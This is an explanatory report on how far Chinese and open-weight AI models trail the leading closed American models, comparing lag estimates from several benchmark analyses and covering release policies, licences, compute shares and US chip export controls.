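# Chinese and open-weight AI labs at the frontier, and the debate over who reaches AGI first

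## What do frontier, open-weight and AGI mean, and who is competing?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best American models are ahead, by months rather than years on most measures. Their makers sell access to them but keep the models private, while most of the Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. Politicians, executives and researchers often describe the competition as a race between the two countries to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others doubt that China is trying to get there first, or that doing so would be worth much.

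A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of any model at the time, so which models qualify changes every few months. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and most people mean those three companies when they talk about the frontier. Marketing departments use the word more loosely. Amazon (2026) called its new model Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", although Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's own private software engineering test and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

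### Weights, and what a download gives you

All of these are large language models, which are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text or computer code one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. To run the model, a person needs only its weights and code.

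The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte reduces that to 1.4 terabytes, which is still far more than a single consumer graphics card can handle, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* for the Chinese technology site ITHome. So although anyone can download the model, mostly only companies with a rack of suitable chips can run it.

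Most current flagship models are *mixtures of experts*, in which a small routing network picks a few blocks of the model to process each token. K3.1 Pro, for example, uses about 104 billion of its weights at a time. Using only some of the weights makes a model cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may require any of the other blocks.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a *closed* model only through the developer's own service, such as a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and is billed by the token. A developer cannot alter or recall a downloaded copy, even if it stops offering the model itself. For example, on September 10, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro, its previous flagship,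 and that from September 14 all requests for it would go to the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers of the hosted service had four days' notice, but anyone who had downloaded V4-Pro still has it.

Other companies can host an open model too. eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the open-weight models that Amazon's cloud business added in late 2025. An American firm can therefore use a Chinese model without sending any data to China.

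People often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight. Weights alone are not enough to rebuild a model the way a programmer can rebuild a program from its source code, because the training data is missing and usually the training code as well. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle come with all of these, but DeepSeek's and Moonshot's flagship models do not.

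Licences also differ. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) reported that V4.1-Flash carries the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits commercial use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro, and Amazon did the same for Ergo, according to *Ergo launch*, a page in the software directory TrustList. A business has to read those custom licences before it builds on either model.

### Training and testing

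Training has two stages. In *pre-training*, the model works through trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict the next one. The resulting model has learned a lot but follows instructions poorly. *Post-training* makes it useful. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Sometimes these come from a stronger model, and training on them is called *distillation*. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well.

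Post-training used to be a small addition to pre-training. For its M4 model, the Chinese company MiniMax devoted the equivalent of 20% of the computing power used to pre-train it to reinforcement learning alone, and trained specialist models in 28 domains before merging them. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further post-training Kimi K3, which came out in July, and also changed some of the layers that handle long texts. Three months of mostly post-training improved the model's ability to carry out tasks far more than its knowledge. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model's score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model has to carry out jobs at a computer's command line, and from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

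Both of those tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once all or most models have effectively solved a benchmark, it can no longer separate a good model from a very good one. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls such a benchmark "saturated" and gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

Benchmarks also give conflicting results, sometimes sharply so. Amazon tested the Chinese model K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on two sets of software engineering tasks. K3.1 Pro won by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public benchmark, but Opus won by 85.3 to 58.6 on private tasks from Amazon's own businesses. Developers may have tuned their models to the public test, or the private tasks may involve different work; two scores are not enough to tell. Rankings also vary. K3.1 Pro came fourth overall on Artificial Analysis's combined index at its launch, but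 thirteenth on Agent Arena, which estimates quality from what happens in real users' sessions (complaints, corrections, failed commands).

### AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, but definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ties the term to jobs and requires the system to act on its own. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead. A system counts as "competent" AGI when it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and higher levels require better performance. The paper treats autonomy separately.

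The definitions differ on whom the machine is compared with (a typical adult, a typical professional, the best expert alive), which tasks count, and whether a person may still be checking the work. These choices affect who appears to be ahead. In Amazon's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84.4 and K3.1 Pro scored 89.0 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks. On Amazon's internal test of very long software projects, Fable scored 72.6 and K3.1 Pro 13.1. Someone who defines AGI as competence at ordinary office tasks would call the two models level, while someone who defines it as the ability to carry out a large project alone would put K3.1 Pro far behind. Claims about who will reach AGI "first" therefore need a definition, which many people who make them do not give.

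### The companies

On the American side, Gul's Fortune commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts three companies founded to build models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and a few technology giants that joined them. Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

China has dozens of AI developers, with more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, a consumer electronics maker, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for almost a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A model from Meituan, a food delivery company, reached OpenRouter's top three. OpenRouter's customers compare models, often on price, so its rankings reflect popularity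 more than capability.

The main developers stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Developer | Country | Release policy | Latest flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Open weights, own licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | Open weights, MIT licence | V4.1-Flash |
| Alibaba | China | Largest model closed, smaller ones open | Qwen4-Max |
| Z.ai | China | Open weights | GLM-5.3 |
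| MiniMax | China | Hosted first, weights to follow | M4 |
| Xiaomi | China | Has published MiMo weights | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| ByteDance | China | Main models closed | Seed series |
| Anthropic | US | Closed | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | US | Closed, apart from gpt-oss | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | US | Closed, apart from the Gemma models | Gemini 4 |
| Meta | US | Sells Muse Wonder by API; Muse Spark Open is open | Muse Wonder |
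| Amazon | US | Open weights for Ergo | Ergo |
| Mistral | France | Open weights for its flagship | Mistral Large 4 |

"Chinese" and "open-weight" are not interchangeable. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Seed models closed. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights on November 16, which Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presented as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. The break is smaller than it sounds because Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model to come with weights, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba has opened its largest model only once, but it has promised to keep opening smaller ones.

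A model can also fall between the two categories temporarily. MiniMax launched M4 through its API in early December and plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). DeepSeek now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported on December 5. A future DeepSeek model could therefore be approved for hosting without being approved for weight release.

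Still, the Chinese and open-weight groups overlap heavily at the top. Amazon had an incentive to make Ergo look good, but its announcement shows Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks. This overlap is why writers use the two terms interchangeably, which leads to mistakes when they quote measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but that figure covers open-weight models from any country and excludes Qwen4-Max and ByteDance's closed models.

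### How the open models got here

The line of open-weight models began in the West, when Meta released the weights of Llama to approved researchers in February 2023. They leaked onto the internet within days. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for general download, but it performed well below the closed models. On an index of four benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with the best result of the period set to 100, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The French company Mistral narrowed the gap with Mixtral in December 2023. An open model did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and by then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4o.

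DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, at 94.1 to 95.5 on the same kind of composite. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI judged it a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Few people outside the field had heard of the company, and according to Gul, the surprise cut the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion.

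*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. But the largest open releases of 2026 came from China. DeepSeek released V4 in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, according to the investor Tunguz. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4 (November 5 in Beijing).

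Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model, on December 1. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters. Customers can rent it from Amazon or download it from Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

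## How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about one month to ten. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone include both two and eight months. The *lag* is how long ago the leading models reached the level that the trailing model has now.

Estimates for Chinese models differ little from those for open-weight models from any country. Limiting the analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier to Chinese models gave nearly the same results for dates back to July 2024.

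### Matching a model to an earlier one

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a new open model, then count the days between their releases. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4.

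By December 3 the lag had grown by 29 days, to 93, because K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and its score was the same. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It also depends on which release date is used, since Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since October 23, and using that date gives a lag of 52 days.

By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind, so it trails Kimi K3, the best Chinese one, by about three months.

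*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, uses Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index instead. It matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lag of 2.2 months, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. Among the 23 models that set an open-weight record, DeepSeek V3 had the longest lag, at 9.8 months in December 2024.

Matching is easy to check, but how reliable the result is depends on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) complained that tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and that it doesn't account for the difficulty of each test. The blogger thinks the index measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly.

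### Timing each threshold

The 17-benchmark analysis treats every test separately. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and starts a clock when the first closed model crosses one. The clock stops when the first open model crosses the same threshold. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and it crossed several thresholds on several benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, about 4.3 months later. (That is the same interval as Raschka's 130 days.)

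The results are based on about 110 of these crossings. As of roughly May 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose maintainers do not publish the questions.

The method works properly only if every important model has taken every test, which is rarely true. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first, and the people running the analysis overruled some of them. Luck also creates a bias, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a better run than usual. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of a lucky run, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

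### Putting many tests on one scale

The research group Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together, so it can score models on the same scale even if they were given different tests.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch then finds the single capability number for each model that best predicts all its scores.

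CAISI (2026) works with individual tasks. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it published on May 1, the probability p that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time.

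So the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When you compare two models on the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so a given gap in capability θ multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales its results so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, or with odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and succeeds about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, so easy tests show little difference between the two models.

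To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model that performed about as well as V4. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

Often there is no earlier model with a matching score. In Epoch AI's published scores, Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026, so it was eight months behind if you compare it with GPT-5, or five if you compare it with Gemini 3 Pro. You can interpolate between the two, or fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, as scaling01 did alongside the simpler comparison. Trend lines depend less on exactly when models were released, but they are slow to show a real break, such as one company suddenly doing much better than its predecessors.

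### The lag is not a forecast

The *forward gap* is the time the trailing side needs to reach the leader's present level. It equals the lag only if both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, while the trailing side gains 12. The leader was at the trailing side's level six months ago (8/16 of a year), so the lag is six months. The forward gap is eight months (8/12 of a year), and the leader will have improved further by then.

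In July 2026, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on April 7. It gave Mythos an ECI score of 161, converted from Anthropic's own published version of the index. The trend line for the best Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The steeper trend line for Moonshot's models reaches it in late December 2026, after 8.6 months. Both projected lags are much longer than the lag of about five months scaling01 found for Kimi K3.

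These forecasts depend heavily on which index is used. On the ECI, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models never meet, but on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027.

One forward gap has already closed, at least on one index. Claude Fable 5, whose ECI score of 160 is close to the estimate for Mythos, came out on June 9. In Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro had passed it by November 4, less than five months later. That is faster than the ECI forecasts suggest, although Artificial Analysis's indexes generally show Chinese models closer to the frontier than the ECI does.

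### The estimates side by side

Kimi K3 prompted the most heated debate about the gap. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to "weeks". The estimates in scaling01's article were 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score, or 6.1 months using the ECI trend lines.

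A week before K3's release, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, so the lag was about six months.

| Model | Released | Who measured it, and on what | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI read them | 2 |
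| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, nine benchmarks | 8 |
| Best open models | to about May 2026 | 17-benchmark analysis, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Best open models | to about May 2026 | 17-benchmark analysis, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
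| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, nine benchmarks | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Best open models | since January 2026 | Epoch AI, ECI average | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Raschka, Progress Index | 2.1 |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also estimates the lag using *time horizons*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted trends to data from the testing organization METR and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

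The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated the gap at 3 to 12 months in a 2026 report, according to the Chinese summary in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The range is so wide that it is hard to dispute and not very useful.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which put the difference in performance at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages are hard to interpret. If a test has a maximum score, the gap shrinks as both sides approach it, whether or not the weaker side is catching up in any useful sense. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5 has 150 ECI points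 and GPT-5.5 has 158, a difference of about 5%, but OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

Epoch says the gap since January has averaged 8 points, "similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5", but that the lag has averaged only four months. K2.6 was at least five months behind on the same scores. The discrepancy may come from how Epoch calculates its averages. Either way, four months looks like the low end of what the ECI supports.

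### Why the estimates disagree

The rows for DeepSeek V4 Pro are the most useful because only the tests differ between them. CAISI's results were as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
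| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and maths tests, which fits DeepSeek's description of V4 as about two months behind. It loses on the table's four other tests, by up to 17 points. V4 can therefore look nearly caught up or far behind, depending on which tests are chosen.

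One explanation for the pattern is that developers train towards public tests. Sometimes the questions end up in the training data, but probably more often a company runs reinforcement learning on practice tasks it has built to closely resemble a well-known benchmark. SemiAnalysis considers this easy, and it would explain why the lag in the 17-benchmark analysis nearly doubles on private questions. SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the firm's composite. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. V4 had scored 44% on the same test two months earlier.

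Private tests have problems too. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and companies that ran their models on ARC-AGI-2 through an API may have exposed its questions. Both would mostly help closed models, so the estimated gap of 8 to 10 months could be too long.

Training towards public tests can't be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive is public too and V4 did worst on it. Chinese models also seem to be weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93% on SMT 2025, compared with 92% for GPT-5. But it solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5. CAISI had found the same pattern with DeepSeek V3.1 two months earlier. An index weighted mostly towards exam questions will therefore show a small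 gap.

Hosting can also distort the results. To keep private questions private, testers often run Chinese models through another provider instead of the developer's own service. Epoch's table, for example, lists runs of Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks and GLM-4.7 on Together, both American hosts. A faulty setup at the host can make a model perform slightly worse without anyone noticing, which would increase the measured lag, especially on private tests.

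Who measures the gap may also affect the result. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published with CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, opened with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". DeepSeek and Moonshot also choose which benchmarks to report. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed for Kimi K3, 24 covered vision and agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents.

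### Can CAISI's eight months be trusted?

CAISI's estimate of V4's lag is the longest for any single model in 2026, and it comes from a government that wants American AI to win. Its method therefore deserves scrutiny, and it has some real weaknesses.

CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. Of the nine benchmarks used to test V4, three covered mathematics, but only one covered cybersecurity (CTF-Archive) and one abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2). V4's results on those two were among its worst, and they counted for a lot because each made up a whole domain. CAISI also ran only a subset of the CTF-Archive tasks and used the statistical model to estimate V4's results on the rest. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps it private. CAISI's formula also assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well, while Epoch's version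 includes slopes that allow this to vary.

A later choice by CAISI also favors the American models. For the capability tests in its July assessment, it used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. That makes sense for measuring what the models can do, but ordinary customers get the versions with the safeguards on.

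Most suspicions that CAISI treated the Chinese models unfairly have good answers. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results. It ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, which rules out a bad third-party host, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score as a check. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt on the maths tests, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are about six points lower than the official ones, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 show the same gap. The evaluation also includes findings in DeepSeek's favour that a biased evaluator would have left out, such as V4 costing less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

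CAISI's results deserve to be taken seriously mainly because others without its interests got similar ones. SemiAnalysis found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release, and CAISI also paired those two models. The private half of the 17-benchmark analysis gives an even longer lag than CAISI does. A reasonable estimate is that V4 was eight months behind on unfamiliar and practical tasks and two months behind on exam questions, so the headline figure depends on how the two are weighted.

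### Is the gap shrinking?

The gap to the frontier shrank during 2026 on public composite benchmarks. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. When K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on the Intelligence Index, against 53 for Fable 5.1 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had previously scored so highly relative to the frontier. Mozilla's report shows a gap of 5 ECI points on September 1, compared with Epoch's average of 8.

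SemiAnalysis concludes that, across three eras of language models (early scaling, reasoning and agents), the time open models take to catch up has halved with each era. It measures how long they took to catch the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, this took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. But the trend is based on only three points, and SemiAnalysis chose the eras in hindsight. Also, by the time open models pass the first closed model of an era, the closed companies have usually released a better one. The newsletter Interconnects AI says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

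Other evidence suggests that the gap is not narrowing. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it had been growing since early 2025, on both public and private tests. Around October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, compared with four months in its 2026 estimate. Epoch's gaps in points, 7 then and 8 now, are not comparable, because it refits the whole scale as it adds results. The distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for example, went from about 6 points to less than 3. Llama 3.1 405B's lag of 71 days in July 2024 was only slightly longer than K3.1 Pro's 64 days.

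CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but some of that improvement may come from a change in benchmarks. The July set did not include the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests. CAISI's estimate for cybersecurity alone was shorter, at about four months.

The CAISI and 17-benchmark figures also predate Kimi K3. The best evidence from private tests of K3.1 Pro comes from Amazon's own software tasks, where it scored 27 points below Opus 5.5. Amazon had its own model to sell, but it gained little by making one rival look worse than another. Most likely, Chinese labs narrowed the gap on public tests during the second half of 2026, but much of the gap on private tests remains. The gap could also widen again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation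 might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these estimates use release dates, which suits customers because they can only use released models. But predicting who will reach AGI first requires knowing what the companies have internally, and release dates are a poor guide to that.

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to SemiAnalysis. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. SemiAnalysis estimates that Fable's release came about 114 days after Mythos finished training.

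Chinese companies also hold their models before release, so the real lag differs from the public one by the difference between the two companies' delays. Suppose that Anthropic held Fable 5.1 for 114 days after training it and Moonshot held K3.1 Pro for 30. (The first number is borrowed from Mythos, and the second is invented.) The public lag of 64 days would then mean that Moonshot finished its model 148 days after Anthropic did. If Moonshot held its model for longer than Anthropic did, the real lag would be shorter than the public one.

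Changes in release policy can therefore look like changes in capability. If an American company delays a model by two months, Chinese models appear to catch up by two months, even though neither side's capabilities have changed. In July, scaling01 suspected that such delays partly explained how close Kimi K3 appeared to be, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 because the legal situation for releasing such models was unclear. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, less than seven weeks after Kimi K3. That timing fits the suspicion, but it doesn't show when Anthropic finished training the model or why it waited.

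## How do Chinese labs stay close with less computing power?

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, even though China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or *compute*. Chinese developers can also afford far less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter by the third quarter of 2026.

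Chinese labs stay close partly because they reach each level of capability later, when it takes less compute. They also design their models to need less compute, copy methods that other labs have tried, and train on the outputs of American models. Nobody has good numbers for how much each contributes.

### China's share of the chips

Analysts often measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's later *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese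 companies rent abroad, and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of a world total of 20 million.

China's share is small partly because the United States restricts what Nvidia and its competitors can sell there. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these export controls, which have changed direction several times (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

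| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | The US tightens the limits |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into three tiers and aims to limit China's use of data centers abroad |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits |
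| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports itself |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | BIS reminds exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

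Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a licence to send Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dropped that presumption for chips below certain limits on processing and memory speed. The H200 falls below them, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay American orders, and can send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The US also charges a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official overseeing BIS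 had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

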